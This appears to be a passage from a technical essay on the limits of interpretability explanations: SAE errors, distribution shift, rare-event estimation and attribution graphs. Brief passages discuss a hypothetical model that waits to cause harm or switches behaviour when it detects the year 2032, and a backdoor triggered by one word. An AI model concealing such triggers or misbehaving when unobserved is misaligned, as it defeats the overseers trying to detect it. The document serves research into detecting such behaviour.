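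The sample is the more serious limitation for inputs unlike ordinary text. A feature active on one token in a million would probably not appear among 247,000 activations. It would then contribute nothing to either part of the measured error, so the split between them cannot show how many such features exist.

### Which features are missing?

A well-known case of missing features comes from Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list all of London's boroughs when asked, but an SAE with 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites this case as motivation.

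O'Neill and colleagues argue that an SAE trained on all kinds of text uses its limited capacity on common, generic patterns. They trained SAEs only on medical questions and answers, about 195,000 examples, using activations from layer 20 of the two Gemma 2 models, and compared these with the general-purpose SAEs that Engels and colleagues had studied. The medical SAEs explained 15–20% more of the variance and recovered more of the model's loss. Many of their features represented specific medical concepts, such as infectious mononucleosis or the hair cells of the inner ear, whereas the general SAE's features on medical text included the word "often" and the articles "a" and "an".

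O'Neill and colleagues also applied the linear test to the error. The medical SAEs left less error in total, and a linear map could predict less of it, as one would expect if the general SAE's linear error consisted partly of medical features that it had no room for. They describe the remaining error as smaller and more purely nonlinear. Their nonlinear measure is a share of the activation's variance, and they report a higher value for the medical SAEs. Taken literally, the nonlinear part grew while the total shrank, which would not fit well with the idea of a fixed nonlinear floor. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the subject matter, because they also put all their examples into a uniform format, which is easier to reconstruct than varied text.

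Their conclusion that a reasonably sized SAE can learn all the features needed for one domain seems too strong, given the nonlinear error that remains. It would also apply only to that domain. A medical SAE is not trained to represent the features of legal or military text, so a prompt that combines medicine with another subject could still depend on features the SAE lacks.

Experiments with artificial data suggest that the size of the error is a poor guide to the number of missing features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test using 3,200 known, equally common features, which let the researchers check which ones each SAE found. Three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, and one of these, BatchTopK, found only three. The fourth, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active features on each input, recovered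 99.9%. In a second test, TopK recovered only 43% and the other designs between 7 and 9%. The researchers concluded that training for reconstruction favours the most frequent features.

An SAE can evidently rebuild familiar activations from directions that are not the true features. These directions may be blends of features that often occur together, in which case the reconstruction would be good until an input combined the features differently. SAEs may find the true features more reliably in real language models than in the artificial data, but nobody has a list of a real model's true features to check against.

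### Errors that come from the fitting

A few very large values in a model's activations can make an SAE look better than it is. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied these massive activations, which appear in only a few dimensions and at a few token positions. They can make up to 99.9% of an activation's variance lie along one direction. An SAE reconstructs this direction almost perfectly and so explains nearly all the variance, however badly it does on the rest. If w is the direction's share of the variance, then

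FVU outside the direction ≈ total FVU / (1 − w)

In Qwen 2.5 7B, SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Across the models that Delisle and Tan tested, SAEs left 12–33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

An SAE can also introduce errors of its own when it represents this direction. It could use one feature, but dozens of features that each point partly along the direction work equally well if their other components cancel out. SAEs trained from different random starting points ended up with different sets of such features. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage had no match in a second SAE trained on the same data. In the models that Delisle and Tan checked, most of this damage came from upsetting the cancellation. So a feature can look important to the model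 largely because of how the SAE happened to divide up one direction.

Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards, which made the important features far more consistent between runs. This also reduced the error outside the direction by 33.9% in Qwen 2.5 7B, but by only 0.8–4.9% in the other models they tested. So in most models, this fitting problem explains little of the remaining error.

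### Are the errors unusually harmful?

The direction of an SAE's reconstruction error affects the model's predictions, which suggests that the error is not harmless noise. In 2024, Wes Gurnee tested this in GPT-2 small with two million tokens of text. He replaced an activation with either the SAE's reconstruction or a random point at the same distance from the original, and measured the change in the model's predictions by KL divergence. For SAEs trained on the residual stream, the reconstruction changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random point. The gap remained when he replaced the activation at only one token, so it did not depend on errors building up over a passage. Gurnee called the errors pathological and suggested that SAEs might be missing important parts of the model's representations.

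The random points may have been too easy a comparison. Real activations vary a lot in some directions and very little in others, while a random point is equally likely to lie in any direction. Heimersheim and Mendel found that GPT-2 was much less sensitive to purely random directions than to ones that matched the mean and covariance of real activations. But they moved each activation towards another one, which also partly subtracts the original. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, showed that this subtraction itself has a large effect. Heimersheim later added a note to his report with Mendel saying he was less confident in its results on directions.

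Lee and Heimersheim used the difference between two unrelated activations as the direction instead. They reproduced Gurnee's result with purely random directions, but most of the excess disappeared against the new baseline. In layer 6, the SAE's error had nearly the same effect as the baseline. The comparison varied considerably in other layers, and they did not explain why.

The result removes the reason for calling the errors pathological, but it does not mean they are harmless. If features are directions, the difference between two real activations is a mixture of features. SAE errors change the output about as much as such mixtures do, so they could consist of missing features. This isn't proof, because artificial directions with only the right covariance had almost the same effect as real mixtures. The comparison also uses averages over two million tokens, which may hide variation. Gurnee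 had found wide variation around his own average, as many reconstructions were about as harmful as random points and many others were far worse.

Lee and Heimersheim also examined end-to-end SAEs, which researchers train to preserve the model's output instead of its activations. Such an SAE can have a large reconstruction error that barely affects the predictions. When Lee and Heimersheim moved activations farther along the direction of this error, the output changed little at first, then changed sharply beyond a distance of about 50. The average distance between two real activations was about 82. Nobody knows whether an unfamiliar prompt would push the error that far, but the experiment shows that an error with little effect at the size seen on ordinary text can change the output sharply if it grows in the same direction.

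### What the errors do inside a circuit

The AI Safety Camp team that found the two groups of prompts in the agreement circuit also investigated the role of the SAE errors there. The most important errors were in the residual stream at the last word of the prompt, just before the model predicts the verb. Marks and colleagues' diagram of the circuit showed strong connections between the errors in successive layers. The team suspected that the model built a feature for "plural subject" over several layers. An SAE trained on one layer might capture the finished feature but miss the intermediate steps, which would then end up in the error.

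To test whether the errors served only to build the plural-subject feature, the team replaced the errors at the last word with their averages in all but the final two layers. Faithfulness fell to 0.13. They then set selected features in later layers back to their original values. Restoring about 25 features from layers 18 and 19 brought faithfulness back only to roughly 0.8. If the errors' only role had been to build the plural-subject feature, restoring that one feature in layer 18 should have repaired the circuit.

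Much of the errors' influence on the verb therefore seems to pass through features that the SAE captures. A researcher could often predict the verb by reading those features in layer 18, but would not know how the model had computed them. On an unfamiliar sentence, the unexplained steps could give these features different values, and someone working only from the earlier features would not predict the change.

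The team did not establish that the errors contain intermediate steps. The errors might instead contain ordinary features that the SAEs missed, or older features that the model still uses alongside newer ones. The team thought it odd that about a dozen SAEs in a row would miss features for something as common as verb agreement. But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that structure spread across layers does not by itself force an error in any one layer. Each layer's activations still contain that layer's share of the computation, which an SAE could in principle learn to represent. The team tried to train a dictionary that covered several layers at once, which could have tested this more directly, but spent most of the effort on training problems that it did not solve.

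A commenter on the team's report used Engels and colleagues' division of the error to suggest a simpler explanation. The errors might carry no useful information, and restoring them might matter only because it keeps the activations within their normal range. Later layers might fail on a bare reconstruction because they have never received anything like it. The team replied that replacing the error from a plural-subject prompt with the error from a singular-subject prompt pushes the model towards the singular verb form. A vector that only kept activations in range should not do that. The commenter agreed that this weakened the explanation, but thought both effects might be present.

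The team's other results do not settle which explanation is right. Setting an error to zero should take activations further out of range than replacing it with its average, and it did more damage when the team removed errors from several adjacent layers. But when the team also restored the later features, setting the errors to zero did less damage than averaging them, and faithfulness reached 1 with 100 restored features. The commenter proposed restoring the linear and nonlinear parts of the errors separately. If the linear part repaired the circuit, missing features would be the more likely explanation. If only the nonlinear part did, the errors might just be keeping the activations in range. The team said it would be keen to try something like this, but its report contains no such experiment.

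## Why does a small average error say so little about other inputs?

Variance explained, loss recovered and faithfulness are averages over a set of inputs. A small average error on one distribution guarantees a small average error on another only if no kind of input is much more common in the second than in the first.

### Reweighting the average

Let P be the distribution on which researchers measured the remainder r(x), and Q the distribution on which they want to use the explanation. Write p(x) and q(x) for the probability (or density) of an input x under each. The mean squared remainder under Q is the sum of r(x)² q(x) over all inputs. Multiplying and dividing each term by p(x) gives

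E_Q[r²] = Σ r(x)² · (q(x)/p(x)) · p(x) ≤ B · E_P[r²]

where B is the largest value of q(x)/p(x) on any input. The inequality holds because replacing every ratio with the largest one can only increase the sum. *Towards a Unified Analysis of Kernel-based Methods Under Covariate Shift* (2023) relies on the same inequality for statistical estimators. Covariate shift means that the inputs change in frequency while the relation between input and output stays the same. That is the situation here, because the model and the explanation are both fixed, so r(x) never changes for a given x.

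Suppose the mean squared remainder is 0.001 under P, and inputs are up to 1,000 times as common under Q as under P. The mean squared remainder under Q is then at most 1,000 × 0.001 = 1. In the earlier example about John and Mary, the explanation predicted a score difference of 3, so the remainder had to exceed 3 in size to reverse the answer. Its square would then exceed 9, so this can happen on at most one prompt in nine under Q and one in 9,000 under P. If some inputs are a million times as common under Q, the bound rises to 1,000 and no longer limits how often the answer could be reversed.

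This worst case can occur. If r is 1 on one input in a thousand under P and 0 on the rest, its mean square under P is 0.001. If Q consists entirely of inputs where r is 1, the mean square under Q is 1, the most the bound allows. If r² were instead 0.001 on every input, its mean under P would be the same, but its mean under Q would be only 0.001.

Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022), in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, also consider a weaker condition, in which q/p may be unbounded but its mean square under P is at most some number V². This covers many more shifts, but the mean squared remainder is then no longer enough to give a bound. A standard inequality gives

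E_Q[r²] ≤ V · √(E_P[r⁴])

The mean of r⁴ gives much more weight to rare, large remainders than the mean of r² does. A remainder of 10 on one input in a million adds 0.0001 to the mean of r² but 0.01 to the mean of r⁴. Researchers could report the mean of r⁴, but to estimate it they would need a sample that included the rare inputs.

If Q contains inputs that never occur under P, the ratio is infinite and gives no bound. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) shows how this limits guarantees. Suppose a researcher uses an explanation to predict a model's behaviour and can decline to predict on some inputs, but wants to predict on at least 90% of them, with at most 5% of those predictions wrong. Even if the explanation is never wrong on familiar kinds of input, nobody can certify this when more than 1 − 0.95 × 0.9 = 14.5% of the new inputs are of kinds that never occur under P. At exactly 14.5%, the researcher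 predicts on all the familiar kinds (85.5% of inputs) and needs another 4.5% to reach 90%. If all of those extra predictions are wrong, the error rate is 4.5/90, or 5%. Collecting more data from P doesn't change the threshold.

### Two invented examples

Both examples in this part are invented, and nobody has measured their numbers in a real model.

In the first, a model contains a branch, a piece of computation that is active on only one training input in a million. An explanation leaves it out but is perfect otherwise. Ignoring the branch costs 10 nats wherever it is active. A nat is the unit of the loss −ln p, so the explained version gives the right token about 1/22,000 of the probability that the full model gives it. Averaged over the training inputs, the cost is 10/1,000,000 = 0.00001 nats. If the damaged baseline is 4 nats worse than the full model, then

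loss recovered = (4 − 0.00001) / 4 = 99.99975%

This is far above the 98 or 99% that Greenblatt asked for. Now suppose that half of the new inputs trigger the branch and that the gap between baseline and model is still 4 nats. The average cost is 5 nats, and

loss recovered = (4 − 5) / 4 = −25%

The explanation now does worse than the damaged baseline. The branch has not changed, but the inputs that trigger it have become 500,000 times more common, so the average error has risen by the same factor.

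In the second example, the model's output is u + v, where u and v are independent and have a mean of zero. On the training data, u has a variance of 1 and v has a variance of 0.0001. An explanation that keeps u and drops v leaves 0.0001/1.0001 of the variance unexplained, or about 0.01%. On the new inputs, the variance of u is still 1 but the variance of v rises to 9, so the same explanation leaves 9/10 of the variance unexplained, or 90%.

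With more training data, the branch would eventually appear, and a researcher who saw it could add it to the explanation. More data would not help with v, which is present in every sample but always tiny, so a researcher who drops components with small effects would drop it. If v follows a normal distribution on the training data, a value of 3 lies 300 standard deviations from its mean, and no sample will ever contain one. Neither bound applies, because q/p is unbounded and its mean square is infinite.

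### Why sampling misses rare behaviour

Finding the branch by running the model on random inputs could take a very large sample. A branch active on a fraction s of inputs appears at least once in n random inputs with probability 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. For a one-in-a-million branch and 65,536 inputs, this probability is about 6%, so the researcher would usually miss the branch. Finding nothing would only rule out, with 95% confidence, branches active on more than about one input in 22,000.

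In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a version of this problem in which they could check their estimates. They estimated how often a small transformer would give a chosen token the highest score on inputs from a chosen distribution. The models had one, two or four layers, and the target tokens had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 (2¹⁶) times. To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran the models on over four billion (2³²) inputs from each distribution. Even in a sample that large, a one-in-a-billion token gets the highest score only about four times.

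One group of methods, importance sampling, draws inputs from a different distribution P′ on which the target token is more common, then corrects for the difference:

Pr_P(target) = E_P′[1(target) · p(x)/p′(x)]

Here 1(target) is 1 if the model ranks the target first and 0 otherwise. This is the same reweighting as before, but because the ratios are known, it converts exactly from one distribution to the other instead of giving an upper limit. It works only if the researcher can find inputs that trigger the behaviour.

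Another group of methods, activation extrapolation, needs no such inputs. The researcher runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a simple statistical description to the activations, and calculates how often activations fitting that description would produce the target. One version splits each activation into a part that points towards the target token and the rest, then pairs every first part with every second part, so a thousand real activations yield a million combinations. This version assumes that the two parts are independent.

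Wu and Hilton found that both approaches beat random sampling and that importance sampling did better. Both researchers work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which hopes to estimate such risks without finding triggers. In the forum thread *What is your opinion on the Low Probability Estimation paper*, someone from that research programme called the result negative for ARC's agenda, though not conclusive.

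When Parulekar and Liu (2026) ran the methods on the same benchmark in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, however, importance sampling often found no trigger for the rarest tokens and returned an estimate of zero. Activation extrapolation avoided zeros but gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest tokens. Their own method reaches a rare event in stages, much as one could treat a one-in-a-million event as six successive one-in-ten events. It was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token. Parulekar and Liu traced some of its worst underestimates to a wrong assumption about how often activations take extreme values. Such an assumption is hard to check in advance because ordinary data contains few extreme activations.

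The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives an example of how one might estimate the probability of a catastrophic output without having an input that triggers it. Suppose the output requires 20 features to be active at once, and each is active on one input in a hundred. If the features are independent, the probability of the output is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. But if a new kind of input makes all 20 features active together, the probability could be as high as one in a hundred, even if no single feature becomes more common.

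The same document considers training a feature dictionary on a mathematically specified distribution that includes catastrophic inputs, so that nobody would have to sample them. The training objective would still be an average. ARC's researchers point out that a feature for lethality might be very informative about the chance of a catastrophe but almost useless for modelling typical inputs, so the dictionary might still omit it. Rare features can therefore be left out even when the average is exact and covers every possible input.

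*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports that calculation beats sampling in at least one simple case, that of wide, untrained networks with random weights. For trained networks, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to find an algorithm that computes estimates from a complete explanation of the network. ARC's *Competing with sampling* says that such an explanation might be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a human, so it would be very different from the partial explanations that most interpretability researchers look for.

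All of these estimates apply to a distribution the researcher has specified. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gave the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. If the specified distribution contains no text that appears to be from 2032, the correct estimate of the probability of bad behaviour is zero. ARC suggests widening the distribution by adding noise, but acknowledges that most of the catastrophic inputs this adds may be unrealistic. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from a small set of test queries to the far larger number that a deployed model receives, and its forecast also depends on past queries being representative of future ones.

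### Overlap between familiar and new inputs

The reweighting bound would be useful if B were small. We can get a lower limit on B by training a classifier to tell inputs from P and Q apart, using equal numbers of each. If q/p never exceeds B, the classifier must be wrong on at least 1/(2B) of the inputs, so a classifier that is right 99.9% of the time implies that B is at least 500. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) proves a similar limit for studies that compare treated and untreated people, where the two groups have to overlap in the same way.

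They also showed that overlap becomes harder to maintain as more characteristics are measured. Each characteristic can add evidence about which group a person belongs to, and the total evidence, measured by KL divergence, is the sum of these contributions. But if the ratio is at most B, the KL divergence of Q from P is at most ln B, however many characteristics are measured.

Evidence can build up quickly over the many tokens of a text. In another invented example, each token of a new document adds an average of 0.01 nats of evidence that the document comes from Q. After 1,000 tokens the total is 10 nats, so B is at least e¹⁰, or about 22,000. After 2,000 tokens B is at least 485 million. Two sources of text can therefore have almost no useful overlap as whole documents even if they are hard to tell apart sentence by sentence.

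A maximum ratio can also be too strict a measure. D'Amour and colleagues note that if a single quantity follows a normal distribution under both P and Q, any difference in its mean makes the ratio unbounded, because the ratio keeps growing further into the tail. Ma and colleagues' mean-square condition still holds when only the mean shifts. Overlap is easier to achieve if P and Q differ in only a few respects, since the ratio then depends only on those.

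The same is true if r depends on only a few properties of the input. B then needs to be small only for those properties, however unfamiliar the rest of the text is. But to use this, a researcher would have to know which properties affect the remainder, and the remainder is by definition unexplained.

### Smoothness

Smoothness could extend a guarantee to inputs that never occur under P. If the remainder changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs, then

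|r(x′)| ≤ |r(x)| + L · distance(x, x′)

for any familiar input x and new input x′. The distance here could be between the two prompts' embeddings. Suppose r has a size of 0.3 on a familiar prompt and the new prompt is 10 units away. If L is 0.1, the remainder on the new prompt is at most 1.3, and an explanation that predicts a score difference of 3 still gets the answer right. If L is 1, the limit is 10.3, which is too weak to help.

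L has to hold at the steepest point, however rare that point is. Multiplying the most that each layer could stretch a difference between two inputs gives a safe value for L. But if each of 30 layers could stretch it by a factor of 1.5, the product is about 192,000. The network's true L may be far smaller, but random sampling cannot establish this, because it could miss a rare steep region just as it misses a rare branch. A proof that covered every input would avoid this problem.

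Some computations are not smooth in any useful sense. Wu and Hilton use the example of SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any text into a string of 256 bits. Changing one character of the text gives an apparently unrelated string. A backdoor that responds to one particular word is simpler, but it also requires L to be large, because two prompts that differ only by that word can produce completely different behaviour.

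Ma and colleagues show that, with a suitable method and enough samples, a function learned under P can have as small an error under Q as desired, as long as the true function is smooth in their sense and the ratio is bounded. In the simplest cases, a tenfold increase in the bound B requires roughly ten times as much data. A mechanistic explanation doesn't benefit in the same way, because researchers keep it small so that people can understand it, and more data will not shrink the part of r that comes from leaving components out.

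Ma and colleagues also found that, when the inputs shift, choosing the smooth function that fits the samples best can be a poor strategy, even though it is optimal when P and Q are the same. The best fit under P may be far from the best fit under Q. Choosing the circuit or dictionary with the smallest average error carries a similar risk. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) derive bounds of this kind for dictionaries in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*.

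### Normalisation layers

Transformers rescale the residual stream before using it, which limits how large the output can become. In the models that Wu and Hilton studied, the scores for all tokens are

scores = LayerNorm(a) · W_U

where a is the final activation and W_U is a matrix with one column for each token. LayerNorm subtracts the average of the activation's entries and rescales the result to a fixed length. Leaving aside any learned scaling, that length is √d, where d is the number of entries. These models have d = 512, so the length is about 22.6. If the columns for "Mary" and "John" differ by a vector of length 1 (an invented figure), the difference between their scores always lies between −22.6 and 22.6. If the explanation's prediction passes through the same LayerNorm, it has the same limits, and r can be at most about 45 in size.

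So the remainder cannot grow forever, and researchers can allow for some inputs that P never contains. If those inputs make up a share m of Q, and |r| is at most R, then

E_Q[r²] ≤ B · E_P[r²] + m · R²

where B is now the largest ratio on the other inputs. With the earlier values of B = 1,000 and E_P[r²] = 0.001, the first term is 1. If 1% of the new inputs are of unseen kinds, the second term is about 20. A finite bound is an improvement on none, but a remainder needs a size of only just over 3 to reverse the answer about Mary, and the cap of 45 is far above that.

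Normalisation can make the unexplained remainder dominate when the explained part of the computation shrinks, even if the remainder itself doesn't grow. As a simplified example, suppose an explained component of size 1 and an unexplained component of size 0.01 point in perpendicular directions, and the network rescales their sum to length 1. After rescaling, the unexplained component still has a size of about 0.01. If the explained component falls to 0.001 on an unfamiliar input, the unexplained component's size after rescaling rises to more than 0.99, although its size before rescaling hasn't changed.

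A cap on the total length also does little to limit growth in individual directions. Parulekar and Liu confirmed that a few entries of the final activation are orders of magnitude larger than the rest, even in these small models. Suppose one of the 512 entries is 100 and the others are all 1. If one of the small entries grows to 20, the total length increases by only about 2%, so the rescaling would leave nearly all of that twentyfold growth in place.

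### From "can" to "does"

It is mathematically possible for a remainder with a tiny average to dominate on other inputs, but that doesn't establish that it happens in trained networks. They may contain no rare branches with large effects and no quiet components that grow three-hundredfold.

There is some reason to expect rare branches. A model trained on a trillion tokens encounters a pattern that occurs once per million tokens about a million times, so training has plenty of opportunity to build something for it. There is less basis for predicting the remainder on inputs that never occur in training, because training neither rewards nor penalises a large remainder on them.

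Deliberate misbehaviour might leave more traces. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that a model waiting for a chance to cause harm would occasionally misjudge whether the chance had come. It would therefore behave catastrophically more often than a harmless model, even on data meant to resemble its training data, though perhaps still too rarely to observe. Part of the mechanism might also be active all the time. For example, a model that changes its behaviour in 2032 has to check the date on ordinary inputs too. But if the check gives the same result on every familiar input, mean ablation will not reveal it.

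To find out whether the remainder dominates, researchers have to run both the model and the explanation on shifted inputs and count how often r reverses the prediction. But a low count is evidence only about the kinds of input they tried.

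## Why can an explanation that is exact on one prompt fail on the next?

Researchers can make an explanation match a model exactly on one prompt by measuring what the explanation leaves out and adding it back. Anthropic does this in its attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how a model arrived at a particular word. The correction is a set of numbers measured on that prompt, and researchers can't use them to work out the correction for a different prompt.

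### Building an attribution graph

The method in *Circuit Tracing* begins with a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can help reconstruct the MLP output of that layer and every later one. On the 18-layer research model, the largest transcoder had 10 million features, with about 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, the transcoder had 30 million features, with 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

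The researchers first ran the 18-layer model with the transcoder in place of its MLPs. This version's most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of the test prompts. The test excluded tokens the original got wrong and easy ones it predicted with over 80% confidence. Errors compound because each layer of the transcoder receives a residual stream that earlier layers have already distorted.

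To study a single prompt p, they build what *Circuit Tracing* calls a local replacement model. They run the original model on p and record its attention patterns (how much each head draws on each earlier token) and the numbers by which its normalisation layers divide the residual stream. They also record the reconstruction error at every layer and token:

e(p) = y(p) − ŷ(p)

For a prompt p, y(p) is the MLP's true output, ŷ(p) is the transcoder's version, and e(p) is the error, y(p) − ŷ(p). The transcoder is then run with attention and normalisation frozen at their recorded values, and e(p) is added to each rebuilt output. This restores y(p), so the final output matches the original model's exactly.

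Freezing attention and normalisation also makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear. The effect equals the earlier feature's activation times a weight that is fixed for this prompt. The sum of all such contributions determines whether the later feature activates and how strongly. These contributions are the edges of the attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the likely output tokens and the error nodes. The researchers trace influence back from the output and keep the most important nodes, usually about a tenth of them.

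For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph has two main routes to "basketball". One runs from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote sports in general. The other runs from Jordan's name to features about basketball.

### The error is a recorded value

An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones. Its value, e(p), is the MLP's output on prompt p minus the transcoder's output, so the exact match is not evidence that the transcoder is accurate. If a transcoder always output zero, e(p) would equal the whole MLP output, and the local replacement model would still match the original exactly.

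Suppose an MLP computes |x| for a single number x, but the transcoder has learned only half of this function, so it outputs x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. For x = −3, the transcoder gives 0, and adding the recorded error of 3 gives the correct answer. For x = 5, the transcoder alone would be right, but adding the old error gives 8. For x = −5, the transcoder gives 0 again, and adding the old error gives 3 instead of 5. Researchers could measure the right error for each new input by running the original model on it, but then they would already have the answer they wanted to predict.

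*Circuit Tracing* compares the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges farther away. The comparison slightly overstates how well the model works near that point, because a first-order Taylor approximation also matches the function's slope there, whereas the recorded error corrects only the value. At x = −3, the slope of |x| is −1 and the transcoder's slope is 0. If x moves to −3.1, the true output rises to 3.1 while the local replacement model's output stays at 3.

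On an unusual prompt, error nodes can dominate the graph. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing software, disguising the request with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had activated the features behind the refusal. This did not surprise them, because the prompt was so unlike typical text. It is only one example, but the unexplained part of the computation did dominate on an unfamiliar input, even though the model behaved as its developers would want.

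### What else belongs to one prompt

Frozen attention patterns are recorded values too. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) points out that the effects in these graphs are exact only given the prompt's attention patterns and normalisation. The graphs have no error node for what this leaves unexplained.

*Circuit Tracing* gives the example of a multiple-choice question asking when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature on the tokens after "(b)", but does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step works through attention. The graph would give a researcher no reason to expect a different answer if 1945 were moved to option A. On further investigation, the researchers found three features that seem to mark correct answers, but could only guess at how the model uses them.

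The graphs also omit inactive features. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that stay inactive when other features respond to a well-known name. The graph for a question about Michael Jordan therefore does not show them by default, but they affect the answer to the same question about "Michael Batkin", an invented name. The researchers found these features by comparing such pairs of prompts.

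The features active on one prompt may be inactive on the next. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Each feature covered only some of the contexts, and larger transcoders had more specialised features.

A wrong label can cause a similar failure. Researchers studying addition in a neural network first thought that one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Both descriptions fit 36 + 59, but only the wrong one predicts that the feature will be active on 37 + 58, whose sum also ends in 5.

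### Connections that do not depend on the prompt

Part of an attribution graph uses the input-independent weights that Dunefsky and colleagues wanted from transcoders. These are the weights, V, of connections that run through the residual stream without passing through attention.

The difficulty is that nearly all features are connected in this way, including many that are never active together on ordinary text. Anthropic calls such connections interference. When its researchers checked a sample of connections in the 18-layer model against about 150 million tokens, a significant proportion of even the largest positive weights joined features that were never active together. To find the connections that matter, they adjusted each weight by how often the two features coincide:

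adjusted weight = V × (average of a_s a_t) / (average of a_t)

where a_s and a_t are the activations of the earlier and later feature. The adjusted connections were much easier to interpret. But if two features never coincide in the sample, their adjusted weight is zero however large V is. An unfamiliar prompt could activate both at once, and a connection that the researchers had discarded would then affect the replacement model at full strength. So the adjustment makes the description depend on the data distribution again.

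### Scoring the error

Anthropic uses two scores to measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. For both, it takes the absolute values of the edge weights and rescales each node's incoming weights so that they add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its rescaled weights, and a node's influence on the output is the total strength of all paths from it to the output.

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that researchers can trace back through features to the prompt's tokens. The rest traces back to error nodes, since every path back from the output ends at either a token or an error node. The completeness score also counts partial explanations. It is the average share of each node's input that comes from tokens and features, with more weight on the nodes that influence the output most.

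Suppose a token activates feature A, A activates B, B activates C, and C determines the output. At each of the four steps, 90% of the input comes from the previous node and 10% from an error node. Completeness is 0.9, but the replacement score is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, because errors enter at every step.

Long chains therefore lower the replacement score more than the completeness score. *Circuit Tracing* compares two graphs of the 18-layer model for one prompt, whose continuation is "telephone". The graph made with the cross-layer transcoder had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. The graph made with a separate transcoder for each layer scored 0.78 and 0.37. The per-layer version tends to have longer chains. On another example prompt, its chains averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 2.3 for the cross-layer version.

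These scores apply to graphs before pruning. Pruned nodes count as errors, so a simpler graph scores lower. On a prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87, while the default 55-node version had 0.70. The researchers do not treat either score as a fundamental quantity to optimise. Neither score drops when a graph fails to explain attention, so even a graph with perfect scores on the multiple-choice question would omit how the model chose its answer.

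### Editing one fact

Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, show how a change to a model can end up in the error nodes when the transcoder wasn't trained on it. They changed single facts in Gemma 2 2B using MEMIT, an editing method that slightly alters the weights of several MLPs. One edit moved the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome. They then built attribution graphs for the original and edited models with the same cross-layer transcoder, which was trained only on the original.

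Across 20 such edits, the replacement score on prompts about the changed fact fell by a median of about 0.3, while completeness fell by about 0.06. Neither score changed much on prompts about related but unedited facts. The graphs remained exact because Friedman and Song measured the errors again for each model and prompt.

New errors at a few important points would explain the difference between the two drops. In the four-step chain above, suppose the share of B's input that comes from A falls from 90% to 50%. The replacement score drops from 0.66 to 0.36, but completeness only drops from 0.9 to about 0.8, because the other steps are unaffected. A real graph has many more nodes, so completeness could fall even less. Friedman and Song likewise conclude that the error nodes absorb what the transcoder can no longer model, but acknowledge that they infer this from two aggregate scores.

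They also retrained the transcoder on the edited model's activations over general text, but this did not restore the replacement score. One possible reason is that general text rarely involves the edited fact, so failing to learn it barely raises the average training error.

This is indirect evidence about unfamiliar inputs, because Friedman and Song changed the model's weights rather than the kind of text it received. An unfamiliar prompt doesn't change the weights, but the model may process it using parts of them that the transcoder never learned to imitate. We can't infer how often that happens from the size of the drop after an edit.

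### The right outputs by the wrong mechanism

Error nodes reveal a poor reconstruction on the prompt where researchers measure them. But *Circuit Tracing* acknowledges that even a transcoder with zero error on its training distribution might have learned a fundamentally different function from the original MLP's, and could have large errors on other inputs. Mechanistic faithfulness is the question of whether the transcoder and the MLP share a mechanism.

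Anthropic's researchers tested this by making the same small change to the activations of the original model and the local replacement model, then comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, meaning their directions differed by about 37 degrees, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over later layers, especially in the size of the effects. The researchers suspect that the frozen normalisation partly causes the differences in size.

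The graphs did better at ranking effects. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the earlier feature. Interventions on groups of features also usually had the effects the researchers expected. But these tests were coarse, because the researchers typically chose the layer where an intervention had the greatest effect and checked only the direction of the result. When attention is frozen, the direct effect of one feature on the next is almost certain to match the graph, so only the later, indirect effects really test the graph.

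### A network that computes |x|

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, built a case where the correct mechanism is known. The network takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each:

yᵢ = |xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

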